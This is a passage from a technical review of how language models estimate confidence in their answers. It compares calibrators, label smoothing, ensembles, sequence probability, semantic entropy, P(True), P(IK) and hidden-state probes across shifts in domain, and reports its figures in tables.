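| 40% | 40.0 | 9.4 | 75% |
| 60% | 60.0 | 23.3 | 50% |
| 80% | 80.0 | 47.8 | 25% |
| 90% | 90.0 | 67.0 | 12.5% |

A perfect confidence ranking lowers AURC by about 89% relative to a random ranking when a fifth of the answers are wrong, but by only 40% when four-fifths are. SearchQA was the hardest of the unfamiliar question sets, and Kamath and colleagues' SQuAD-trained model answered 82% of its questions incorrectly. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 51 there, and the model could answer at most 22.5% of the questions at 80% accuracy.

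The high floor doesn't fully explain the small gains. Given the error rates that Kamath and colleagues measured, the best possible AURC averaged over the five unfamiliar sets is about 26, which is 21 points below MaxProb's 46.73. Dropout closed about 12% of that gap and the classifier about 4%.

### Why the earlier calibrator gained more

Kamath and colleagues closed 19% of the gap with a similar random forest, but they also trained their calibrator on data from an unfamiliar domain, and their test sets mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the 17-dataset comparison, Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data and scored familiar and unfamiliar questions separately. Kamath and colleagues also found almost no advantage on unmixed tests, so the two studies agree in that case.

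Trained selectors also do well on mixed tests of questions about images. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning From Your Peers* (Dancette, 2023) tested models on a mixture with only 10% out-of-domain questions and allowed an error rate of 1%. Models could answer fewer than 5% of the questions when using softmax confidence to decide which to attempt, compared with 25% when using a trained selector.

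### A calibrator that learns from difficulty

In a second paper, *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) propose a better calibrator, based on the idea that a model's mistakes on easy and hard examples should count differently. After each pass through the training data, they record the probability the model gives to each held-out example's correct answer, and then average these probabilities across passes. An example's difficulty is one minus this average. If the correct answer gets 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 after three passes, the average is 0.7 and the difficulty is 0.3.

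The calibrator is again a random forest that learns a graded target. For a right answer, the target is 0.5 plus half of MaxProb or half of the average, whichever is larger. For a wrong answer, it is 0.5 minus half of whichever is smaller. Suppose the model is wrong with a MaxProb of 0.8 on a hard example whose correct answer averaged 0.3. The target is 0.35, compared with 0.10 for the earlier regressor. A confident mistake on a hard example therefore lowers the target less than one on an easy example. The calibrator needs the difficulty score only in training. At test time, it uses MaxProb, the predicted label and simple features of the two sentences, such as their lengths, how many words they share and whether they contain negations or numbers.

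The main out-of-domain gains are 5.64% for inference and 13.9% for duplicate detection. These percentages are shares of the gap between MaxProb's AURC and the best possible AURC, not AURC points.

| Training data → test data | MaxProb AURC | Classifier | Difficulty-based calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 2.78 | +8.97% | +15.81% |
| SNLI → MNLI | 14.22 | +0.40% | +2.19% |
| SNLI → Stress Test | 31.57 | +0.55% | +5.64% |
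| MRPC → MRPC | 6.13 | −0.82% | +6.19% |
| MRPC → QQP | 40.46 | +2.0% | +13.9% |

The 5.64% comes from Stress Test alone, which the group's other paper counts as adversarial. On MNLI, the more natural change of domain, the gain was 2.19%. The gap can't be larger than MaxProb's AURC, so these gains are at most 1.8 points on Stress Test and 0.3 points on MNLI. Within Stress Test, the gain was 8.01% on questions that test competence, 6.60% on those with distracting text and only 0.22% on those with noise such as spelling mistakes.

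The first paper's results can be used to convert the QQP gain into AURC points. In that paper, the classifier lowered the AURC on QQP from 40.46 to 39.82. The same improvement is reported here as 2.0%, so the full gap against which the percentages are measured is about 32 points. The difficulty-based calibrator's 13.9% gain is then about 4.5 points, for an AURC of about 36. Dropout reached 38.21 on the same data.

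The arithmetic also implies that MaxProb ranked answers on QQP no better than chance. A gap of 32 points puts the best possible AURC at about 8.3, which implies an error rate of about 38%. A random order would have an AURC of about 38, slightly better than MaxProb's 40.46. The new calibrator therefore improved the ranking from almost uninformative to slightly informative. Varshney and colleagues compared it only with MaxProb and other calibrators, and suggest that dropout and error regularization could be combined with it.

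### Label smoothing

Label smoothing beat MaxProb out-of-domain for four of the five training sets in the 17-dataset comparison, a better record than later results would suggest. Label smoothing trains the model on softer targets, which often improves calibration. With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and three possible labels, the target is 0.93 instead of 1 for the right label and 0.03 instead of 0 for each of the others.

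Label smoothing can, however, worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image models that differed only in the strength of smoothing. More smoothing made selective prediction worse, even where it improved accuracy.

They explain the effect by comparing the training signal with and without smoothing. Smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit in proportion to the chance that the answer is right. If two answers have equal confidence but one has a 90% chance of being right and the other 40%, a smoothing strength of 0.1 adds a push of 0.09 to the first and 0.04 to the second. The answer more likely to be right loses more confidence, so it can end up ranked below the other.

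Label smoothing did more harm on unfamiliar data. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects and accepted the 10% of images with the highest confidence. Without smoothing, the model got 1.2% of the accepted photographs and 6.4% of the accepted sketches wrong. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, it got 2.3% and 17.8% wrong, and it also accepted more sketches. Dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size before using the largest as confidence recovered most of the loss, but did little for models trained without smoothing.

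The evidence on text is weaker. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) trained DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, on MNLI and tested it on SNLI. They ran each method five times. The table gives excess AURC (in percent), which partly corrects for differences in accuracy.

| Confidence score | Calibration error on SNLI | Excess AURC on MNLI | Excess AURC on SNLI |
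|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 9.8% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Label smoothing | 4.0% | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Dropout | 9.6% | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.8% | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Label smoothing more than halved the calibration error on SNLI but made the ranking 0.7 points worse. That loss could be chance, since the standard deviation between its runs was 0.9. Varshney and colleagues report plain AURC and no accuracies, so some of label smoothing's gains in their tables may come from a more accurate model instead of a better ranking.

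Hashimoto and colleagues propose the method in the last row. It finds the 32 training examples closest to the input and lowers confidence when they are far away or have labels that differ from the model's answer. Its advantage over MaxProb was clear on familiar data but shrank to about 0.3 points on SNLI, roughly the size of the variation between runs. It took 9 seconds on the MNLI test set, compared with 8 for MaxProb and 158 for dropout.

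### Ensembles on shifted text

The 17-dataset comparison did not include ensembles of separately trained networks, the most reliable method on shifted data in tests by Ovadia and colleagues. Two studies from 2022 tried ensembles on text.

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, trained LSTMs from scratch, singly and in ensembles, and fine-tuned several versions of BERT. The models found names in Danish news articles and then in Danish tweets. They also labelled parts of speech in Finnish, first in a standard collection and then in hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry. Ulmer and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well uncertainty tracks the model's loss on each word. τ is 1 when the two rank all words in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when the orders are opposite.

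| Language | Model | Accuracy, familiar / unfamiliar | τ, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | Single LSTM | 93% / 92% | 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Danish | LSTM ensemble | 95% / 94% | 0.44 / 0.45 |
| Danish | BERT with dropout | 94% / 89% | 0.42 / 0.17 |
| Danish | BERT with a density score | 92% / 89% | 0.56 / 0.25 |
| Finnish | Single LSTM | 75% / 69% | 0.29 / 0.19 |
| Finnish | LSTM ensemble | 81% / 75% | 0.29 / 0.19 |
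| Finnish | BERT with dropout | 87% / 81% | 0.14 / 0.08 |
| Finnish | BERT with a density score | 87% / 81% | 0.39 / 0.26 |

The density score measures how close an input's representation is to those of the training examples. Each τ is the best result from several uncertainty measures, and a developer could not pick the best measure without labelled test data.

The ensembles gave more accurate answers than single LSTMs, but their uncertainty was no better at identifying wrong answers. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned BERT models have good uncertainty estimates only on familiar data and that LSTMs are more reliable on unfamiliar text. The Danish results support this, although the unfamiliar set contains only 109 tweets. In Finnish, however, BERT with a density score had the highest τ on unfamiliar text as well. Ulmer and colleagues also found that more training data often made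 BERT's uncertainty less informative on unfamiliar text, and they speculate that longer fine-tuning makes a model forget features that would have raised its uncertainty.

Developers now rarely train a language model from scratch, so ensembles of pretrained models matter more. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, tested ensembles of five on film reviews and then restaurant reviews, on MNLI and then SNLI, and on a multiple-choice test of common sense and then an adversarial version. They used BERT and four similar models. Ensembles made fewer errors than single models but reduced calibration error less than temperature scaling or dropout with 10 runs.

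Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's five members are too alike because they start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in their fine-tuning. A developer still has to fine-tune and run all five. The comparison covers calibration and accuracy but not ranking, so an ensemble of pretrained models might still rank right answers above wrong ones better than MaxProb does on unfamiliar text.

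## Confidence when a large language model writes its own answer

MaxProb suits a model that chooses among labels or phrases. A large language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token its own probability. A single confidence score has to combine these probabilities, and the simplest ways of combining them depend on the answer's length and wording as well as its chance of being right. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups trained replacements for these methods. Most of the replacements did well on familiar questions, but their advantage often shrank or disappeared on other kinds of question.

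### Combining token probabilities

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, each conditioned on the question and the preceding tokens. The mean token log-probability is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a long answer doesn't score lower merely because it has more tokens. Many papers use perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of this average and so ranks answers in the reverse order.

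Suppose a model is asked who wrote two novels. It correctly names George Eliot for *Middlemarch* but names Jane Austen for *Cranford*, which Elizabeth Gaskell wrote. It may give either answer as a bare name or as a short sentence, and each word is one token. The last column shows the mean log-probability converted back into a probability per token.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Mean log-probability | Probability per token |
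|---|---|---|---|---|
| "George Eliot" (right) | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.76 | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| "The author is George Eliot" (right) | 0.50, 0.60, 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.21 | −0.32 | 0.73 |
| "Jane Austen" (wrong) | 0.45, 0.98 | 0.44 | −0.41 | 0.66 |
| "The author is Jane Austen" (wrong) | 0.50, 0.60, 0.90, 0.45, 0.98 | 0.12 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

If both answers are bare names, both scores rank the right one higher. If the model answers in a sentence for *Middlemarch* and with a bare name for *Cranford*, sequence probability ranks the wrong answer higher, at 0.44 against 0.21 for the right one. The words "The author is" lower the right answer's probability by almost three-quarters, although they have nothing to do with who wrote the book.

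Averaging restores the correct order, at 0.73 against 0.66, but the opening words dilute the names, which are the only tokens that matter. The gap between the right and wrong answers is 0.21 for bare names and 0.08 for sentences. Predictable opening words can also raise a wrong answer's average. If the model gave each of the three opening words of the wrong sentence a probability of 0.99, that sentence would average 0.84 and rank above the right one at 0.73.

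Wording distorts both scores in another way. Suppose a model answers a question about the largest city in the United States with "New York" 45% of the time, "New York City" 35% of the time and "NYC" 15% of the time. It is right 95% of the time, but its most likely phrasing has a sequence probability of only 0.45, about the same as the wrong answer "Jane Austen". *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a multiple-choice test in which two of the options are synonyms. A sensible model would split its probability between them, so each would look less likely than it should.

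### Asking the model again

Two other signals avoid some of these problems by running the model more than once. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) proposed one of them, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. The model first writes an answer, then receives a second prompt containing the question, that answer, and a choice between (A) true and (B) false. The confidence is the probability of the token for "true". The answer's phrasing and length matter less because the model's second reply is always a single letter.

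Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on models with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct improved the ratings on short-answer tasks, but helped less with code and long mathematical solutions.

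Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, and a low value means high confidence. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The system samples ten answers and groups two together if a second model judges that each implies the other. If p is the share of the samples in a group, semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups.

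Suppose ten answers to the city question are "New York" four times, "New York City" three times, "NYC" twice and "Los Angeles" once. The first three phrasings form one group of nine, so the semantic entropy is 0.33. If ten answers about *Cranford* are Austen four times, Gaskell three times, Eliot twice and Brontë once, they form four groups and the entropy is 1.28. Without grouping, the city question would also have an entropy of 1.28 and would look just as doubtful.

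The method takes five to ten times as much computation as answering once. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. A related measure, the entropy of sampled answers without grouping, can be high even when the answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that it became less useful on coding problems as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

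### Where sequence probability is strong and where it fails

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of these scores. It covers question answering, school mathematics, translation and summarisation, and rates each method by the prediction-rejection ratio, on which rejecting answers in random order scores 0. The table averages over two models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and groups the answers by length in characters.

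| Answer length | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Agreement among samples | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.51 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
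| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

On answers of one or two characters, sequence probability tied with perplexity for the best score in the table, and on answers of three to six characters it beat every other measure, without extra computation. On answers of 139 to 210 characters it scored 0.38, while agreement among samples, which measures how strongly the sampled answers imply one another, scored 0.78. Part of the decline probably comes from the type of task rather than length, because the shortest answers are mostly letters chosen on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the longest include worked mathematical solutions.

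Vashurin and colleagues criticize many studies for leaving out sequence probability and comparing new methods with weaker entropy scores. They also tested distance-based scores fitted to 1,000 training examples from the same dataset as the test. Most did badly despite this advantage. The simplest, based on the Mahalanobis distance, scored 0.12 on the shortest answers and below zero at every other length. A hybrid that combined such a distance with token probabilities did well on question answering.

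For long texts, a system can score each factual claim separately by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that express it. In biographies written by Mistral 7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.65 for separating supported claims from unsupported ones. A variant that counts an alternative token as uncertainty only if it would change the claim's meaning reached 0.74.

P(True) did worse than random at every length. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that models of this size are too small to judge their own answers. The prompt may also matter, since Kossen and colleagues used a longer version, with ten worked examples and ten sampled answers for each, and it beat trained probes on models of similar size. The early claim that models can rate their own answers therefore holds for large models and carefully built prompts, but a bare question to a small model can produce scores that are worse than random.

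The benchmark contains no change of domain. Sequence probability has no fitted parameters that could fail on new questions, but it could still be unreliable on a mixed test set. If the answers are names in one domain and sentences in another, a single threshold will reject most of the sentences, whatever their accuracy.

### Training a model to predict whether it knows the answer

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to estimate the chance that it will answer a question correctly, before it has written anything. They call this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA and used the fraction that were right as the training target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two-thirds. They added a small output, called a head, to the model and trained it together with the whole network. Unlike abstention training, this produces a score that an operator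 can threshold.

They then tested the head on four tasks unlike trivia: arithmetic, LAMBADA (supplying the missing last word of a passage), writing Python functions, and GSM8K (a set of school word problems). They also trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python together. The figures are AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
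|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

When trained only on trivia, the head ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia, probably because the arithmetic set runs from one-digit sums to products of three-digit numbers, and the hard ones are easy to spot. On the other three tasks its AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.69. Broader training raised its AUROC by 0.13 on GSM8K, which neither version was trained on. This suggests that the head generalizes better when its training data is more varied, though part of the gain may come from the arithmetic problems, the training task closest to GSM8K.

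The trivia-trained head also gave nearly every LAMBADA question a low score. Its Brier score there, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. A system that used this head with one threshold for both trivia and LAMBADA would decline most LAMBADA questions, including those it could answer.

The comparison with raw probability is weak. Kadavath and colleagues found that the average token log-probability of the model's most likely answer somewhat separated right answers from wrong ones. They averaged instead of summing because harder coding problems need longer solutions, so a sum would mix up length and difficulty. But this test measured how well the score identified whether one particular answer was right, while P(IK) predicted whether most of 30 sampled answers would be. The study therefore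 does not show whether the trained head beat average log-probability on unfamiliar tasks.

Another experiment suggests that the head mostly learns how hard questions are in general. Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's head gave an average score of 0.463 to the questions that only A got right and 0.408 to those that only B got right. The difference is in the right direction but small. The head also responds to relevant information in the prompt. It gave a score of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. When the prompt also included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the score rose to 78%, although the head had never been trained on questions with source material.

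### Fine-tuning on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained confidence signals that take a question and the model's proposed answer as input. They collected about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets covering subjects such as school science, common sense and reading comprehension. Using Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, they compared three designs. The first was a probe, a small network that reads the last layer of the unchanged model. The second added LoRA, which trains small extra matrices inside the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The third combined LoRA with a prompt asking whether the answer was correct.

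The main test was MMLU, which has 57 subjects. On the standard multiple-choice version, even the frozen probe beat MaxProb. An open-ended version removed the answer options and used GPT-3.5 as the grader. On that version, the frozen probe was not enough, and good results required training inside the model. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained scores, and gains slowed after about 5,000.

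Kapoor and colleagues tested three kinds of shift. Their training data contained almost no social science, yet the fine-tuned signal did about as well on MMLU's social science subjects as on the others. When they trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, the probe did not generalize, but LoRA with a prompt did better than a probe trained on open-ended questions. The largest shift was to code, which was absent from the training data. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy programming problems, and the baseline was the untrained model's probability that the solution was "True" rather than "False".

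| Model | Correct solutions out of 62 | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

All three models improved by about 0.2, which is a large gain for such a distant shift. But the samples are tiny, and the Llama figure depends on where two correct solutions happen to rank. The baseline is also weak, since an AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The comparison on code leaves out sequence probability.

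The choice of baseline affects the open-ended MMLU results too. Kapoor and colleagues report that perplexity was a poor predictor of whether an open-ended answer was right, and did not get better as the underlying models improved. Vashurin and colleagues found perplexity among the best scores on answers of 7 to 24 characters. The usefulness of raw probability seems to depend on how short and standard the answers are, though the studies also differ in question sets, models and grading. A trained signal that beats perplexity on open-ended MMLU might have a smaller lead on trivia.

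To find out what the fine-tuned signal had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, so that training could only teach which questions the model tended to get wrong. This version did about as well as the frozen probe but much worse than the full method. A classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings from a different model also matched the probe. Frozen probes may therefore get much of their accuracy from recognising hard questions, as a calibrator does when it learns that long passages go with wrong answers. The fine-tuned signal also learned something about whether an answer fits its question.

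### Probes trained on semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues instead trained a logistic regression probe to predict, from the model's activations at the end of an answer, whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Building the training set requires ten sampled answers per question but no reference answers, and the finished probe needs only one sampled answer. They compared it with an accuracy probe, which has the same form but is trained on answers marked right or wrong.

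Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one of four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD without its passages, Natural Questions and BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions. They used 2,000 training examples for the short-answer probes and 1,000 for the long-answer probes. To test transfer, they ran each probe on the other three sets and scored it by AUROC.

On familiar questions, the entropy probe and the accuracy probe performed similarly. The entropy probe's AUROC ranged from 2.0 points below the accuracy probe's to 2.8 points above it, depending on the model. On unfamiliar question sets, the entropy probe had the higher AUROC in every case. With short answers, its lead was 7.7 to 10.5 points on three models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. On models of 70 billion parameters, its lead was 2.2 to 7.9 points.

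Kossen and colleagues suggest that an accuracy probe picks up features tied to its own dataset, such as a subject in which the model is weak, and that these features are of little use on other datasets. Semantic entropy depends only on the model's behaviour, so the model's activations may encode it more directly. BioASQ, where the largest transfer gains occurred, complicates this account. Many of its questions are yes-or-no, which allow few different meanings and so have low entropy, and a probe can score well by recognising the format.

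These gains are relative to another trained probe. Methods that sample ten answers at test time, including semantic entropy, take more compute but beat both probes on unfamiliar questions without training on graded data. An operator who can run the extra samples has little reason to use the probe. The transfer results do not show whether the probe beats sequence probability, which takes even less compute and is a strong alternative given the benchmark results on short answers.

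### Probes that read the answer's key words

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied which tokens in an answer a probe should read. Earlier probes usually read the last token, but in a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues used a second prompt to find the words that state the answer, and trained a linear probe on the activations there.

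The tests covered Mistral and Llama 3 models on ten datasets. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned versions on three of those datasets, and each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. Winobias contains sentences in which a gender stereotype may affect how a model interprets a pronoun. The raw score is the lowest token logit in either the whole reply or only the answer words. The figures are AUROCs.

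| Model | Dataset | Raw score, whole reply | Raw score, answer words | Probe, last token | Probe, answer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Winobias | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | Math | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | Winobias | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
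| Llama 3 8B | Math | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer words won every comparison, but limiting the raw score to those words also improved it a great deal on trivia and mathematics. With Llama 3 on TriviaQA, the probe leads by 0.09 when the raw score covers the whole reply and by 0.04 when both use only the answer. Comparing a probe on the answer words with a raw score over the whole reply will therefore overstate what training adds. The lead on Winobias is much larger, perhaps because errors there follow a pattern that a probe can learn.

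Orgad and colleagues report that their probes lost most of this advantage outside the training dataset, and carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes were no better than logit-based scores, and sometimes worse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has no single internal signal for truth, and advise caution in deploying trained error detectors.

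Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found much the same with linear probes on 16 datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes predicted whether the model would be right with 58% to 76% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on. Most fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, on the other datasets. The exceptions were probes tested on a different dataset of the same kind, either fact-lookup questions or mathematics. In mathematics, a probe trained on one set of word problems sometimes worked as well on another.

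An experiment on the network's internals may help explain this. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu et al., 2025) trained P(IK) probes on eight models, then disabled or restored parts of each network. On questions that rely on recalled facts, the changes that affected the model's accuracy also affected the probe's output, so the same parts of the network seem to produce both the answer and the confidence signal. If other skills rely on other parts, a probe trained on trivia would have little signal to use when the model solves a mathematics problem.

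These results weaken the early hope that a signal trained on one kind of question would work on most others, but they apply mainly to frozen probes trained on a single dataset. Kapoor and colleagues trained parameters inside the model on a mixture of 16 datasets, and neither of the later transfer studies repeats that design. Cohen and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off. That accuracy can fall to 50% when all the scores on a new dataset shift up or down, even if the probe still ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC would distinguish a shift in scores from a loss of ranking, and studies in 2026 measured how ranking declines as questions move further from the training data.

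## Probes on hidden states tested at growing distance from their training data

In *Hidden Failures in Robustness* (April 2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes and tested how well they ranked answers at five distances from the training data. The best probes ranked short answers slightly better than sequence probability did on familiar questions, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. This fits the losses Orgad and colleagues had found earlier.

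### Five distances and one measure

The main experiments use two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and six test sets. SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) have short answers, averaging 2.1 words. PubmedQA (biomedical research questions) and two news summarisation sets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, have long answers, averaging 37.5 words. For each test set, the probe trains on 1,800 examples chosen in one of five ways. The table shows the choices for a probe tested on SciQ.

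| Setting | Training examples |
|---|---|
| In-domain | 1,800 from SciQ |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine other datasets, covering questions and summaries |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 from each of three summarisation sets |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 from SamSum, a set of dialogues with summaries |

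The score is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. An evaluator rejects the least confident answers one at a time, records the average quality of the remaining answers at each step, and averages those figures to get an area A. The ratio compares this area with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (A(score) − A(random)) / (A(perfect) − A(random))

A random order scores 0, a perfect order scores 1, and an order worse than random scores below 0. If every answer is either right or wrong, A is 100% minus the AURC. The ten-answer model in the first section had an AURC of 18.9%, against 11.3% for a perfect order and 40% for a random one. The corresponding areas are 81.1%, 88.7% and 60%, so the model's PRR is (81.1 − 60) / (88.7 − 60) = 0.74. PRR also works with partial credit, which Stacey and colleagues give using AlignScore, a trained model that rates from 0 to 1 how well an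 answer agrees with the reference.

Stacey and colleagues compute PRR for each test set separately and then average the results, so a probe can't raise its score by distinguishing harder domains from easier ones, whereas a calibrator can do so on a mixed test set. Likewise, differences in answer length between domains don't lower the score of sequence probability.

### Short answers

The table gives the average PRR on the three short-answer sets with Llama. The first two probes are small neural networks that take as input the model's hidden states, the activations it computes for each token at each layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The attention probe uses how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, along with the token probabilities. The distance probe learns from how far the hidden states are from those of training examples.

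| Confidence score | In-domain | Leave-one-out | One set, same task | Several sets, different task | One set, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distance probe | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
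| Distance probe combined with sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Sequence probability has the same score in every column because it needs no training. The middle-layer probe beats it by 0.06 in-domain but trails it by 0.11 to 0.31 in the other four settings (0.22 on average). Across several question sets, the probe would have the higher average score only if about four in five sets matched its training data.

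Only one trained method, the hybrid HUQ-SATMD, beats sequence probability out of domain. It scores 0.59 in the leave-one-out setting but below zero when its training data come from a single dataset of the same task.

The scores do not fall steadily from left to right. The probe trained on medical questions (0.26) does worse than the one trained on summaries (0.35), although medical questions are nominally closer to the test. The medical probe scores 0.46 on TriviaQA but only 0.03 on CoQA. A shared task label is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer.

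The case for training a probe is even weaker with Gemma. Its middle-layer probe scores 0.58 in-domain, below sequence probability at 0.64, and between 0.11 and 0.35 outside that domain. The attention probe has the highest in-domain score, 0.66, but this is only 0.02 above sequence probability.

Most of these figures come from one training run each. Stacey and colleagues repeated the Llama middle-layer probe five times on SciQ, where sequence probability scores 0.58. The five runs averaged 0.62 in-domain, 0.51 leave-one-out and 0.29 after training on a different task. The single runs had given slightly higher scores of 0.63, 0.57 and 0.35. The standard deviation between runs was 0.03 in-domain and 0.10 after training on a different task, so any single out-of-domain figure for one dataset is imprecise.

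The size of the gap depends on how answers are marked. With exact-match marking, the middle-layer probe scores 0.70 in-domain, against 0.69 for sequence probability, and between 0.30 and 0.48 elsewhere. With GPT-5 as the judge, the probe scores 0.63 on SciQ instead of 0.35 after training on summarisation sets. Using GPT-5 barely changes the TriviaQA results, where the probe scores 0.38 after the same training and 0.79 in-domain. AlignScore therefore accounts for some of the measured loss on SciQ, but not for the fall on TriviaQA.

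Of the earlier papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training, so they could not have revealed this pattern.

### Long answers

Probes trained elsewhere do not beat sequence probability on short answers, but they do on long ones. On long answers, sequence probability scores −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma, so it ranks answers no better than chance. The middle-layer probe scores 0.32 in-domain with both models. In the four other settings, it scores between 0.03 and 0.12 with Llama and between 0.00 and 0.10 with Gemma.

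The probe outperforms sequence probability throughout, but outside its training data, rejecting answers based on its scores would be only slightly better than rejecting them at random. In-domain, it gives developers with labelled long answers a usable signal that sequence probability does not provide.

Part of the trouble may be that long answers are hard to mark. In a study by Stacey and colleagues, one author chose the better output in 50 pairs from each of three datasets, without seeing the automatic marks. The team then measured how well each automatic marker agreed with these choices, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none. AlignScore reached 0.84 on both SciQ and TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum (95% interval 0.04 to 0.56), where GPT-5 reached 0.52.

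Scores that need no training also failed on the long answers. Measures of agreement among several sampled answers scored at most 0.10, although they did well on long answers in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues. That benchmark used other datasets, including worked mathematics, so the summaries and the marker may be unusually difficult for any confidence score.

The marker also supplies the labels a probe learns from. The next table compares Llama probes trained on AlignScore's ratings with those trained on GPT-5's. GPT-5 marks the test answers in every row.

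| Test data | Training labels | In-domain | Leave-one-out | Several sets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ and TriviaQA | AlignScore | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| SciQ and TriviaQA | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| PubmedQA | AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| PubmedQA | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

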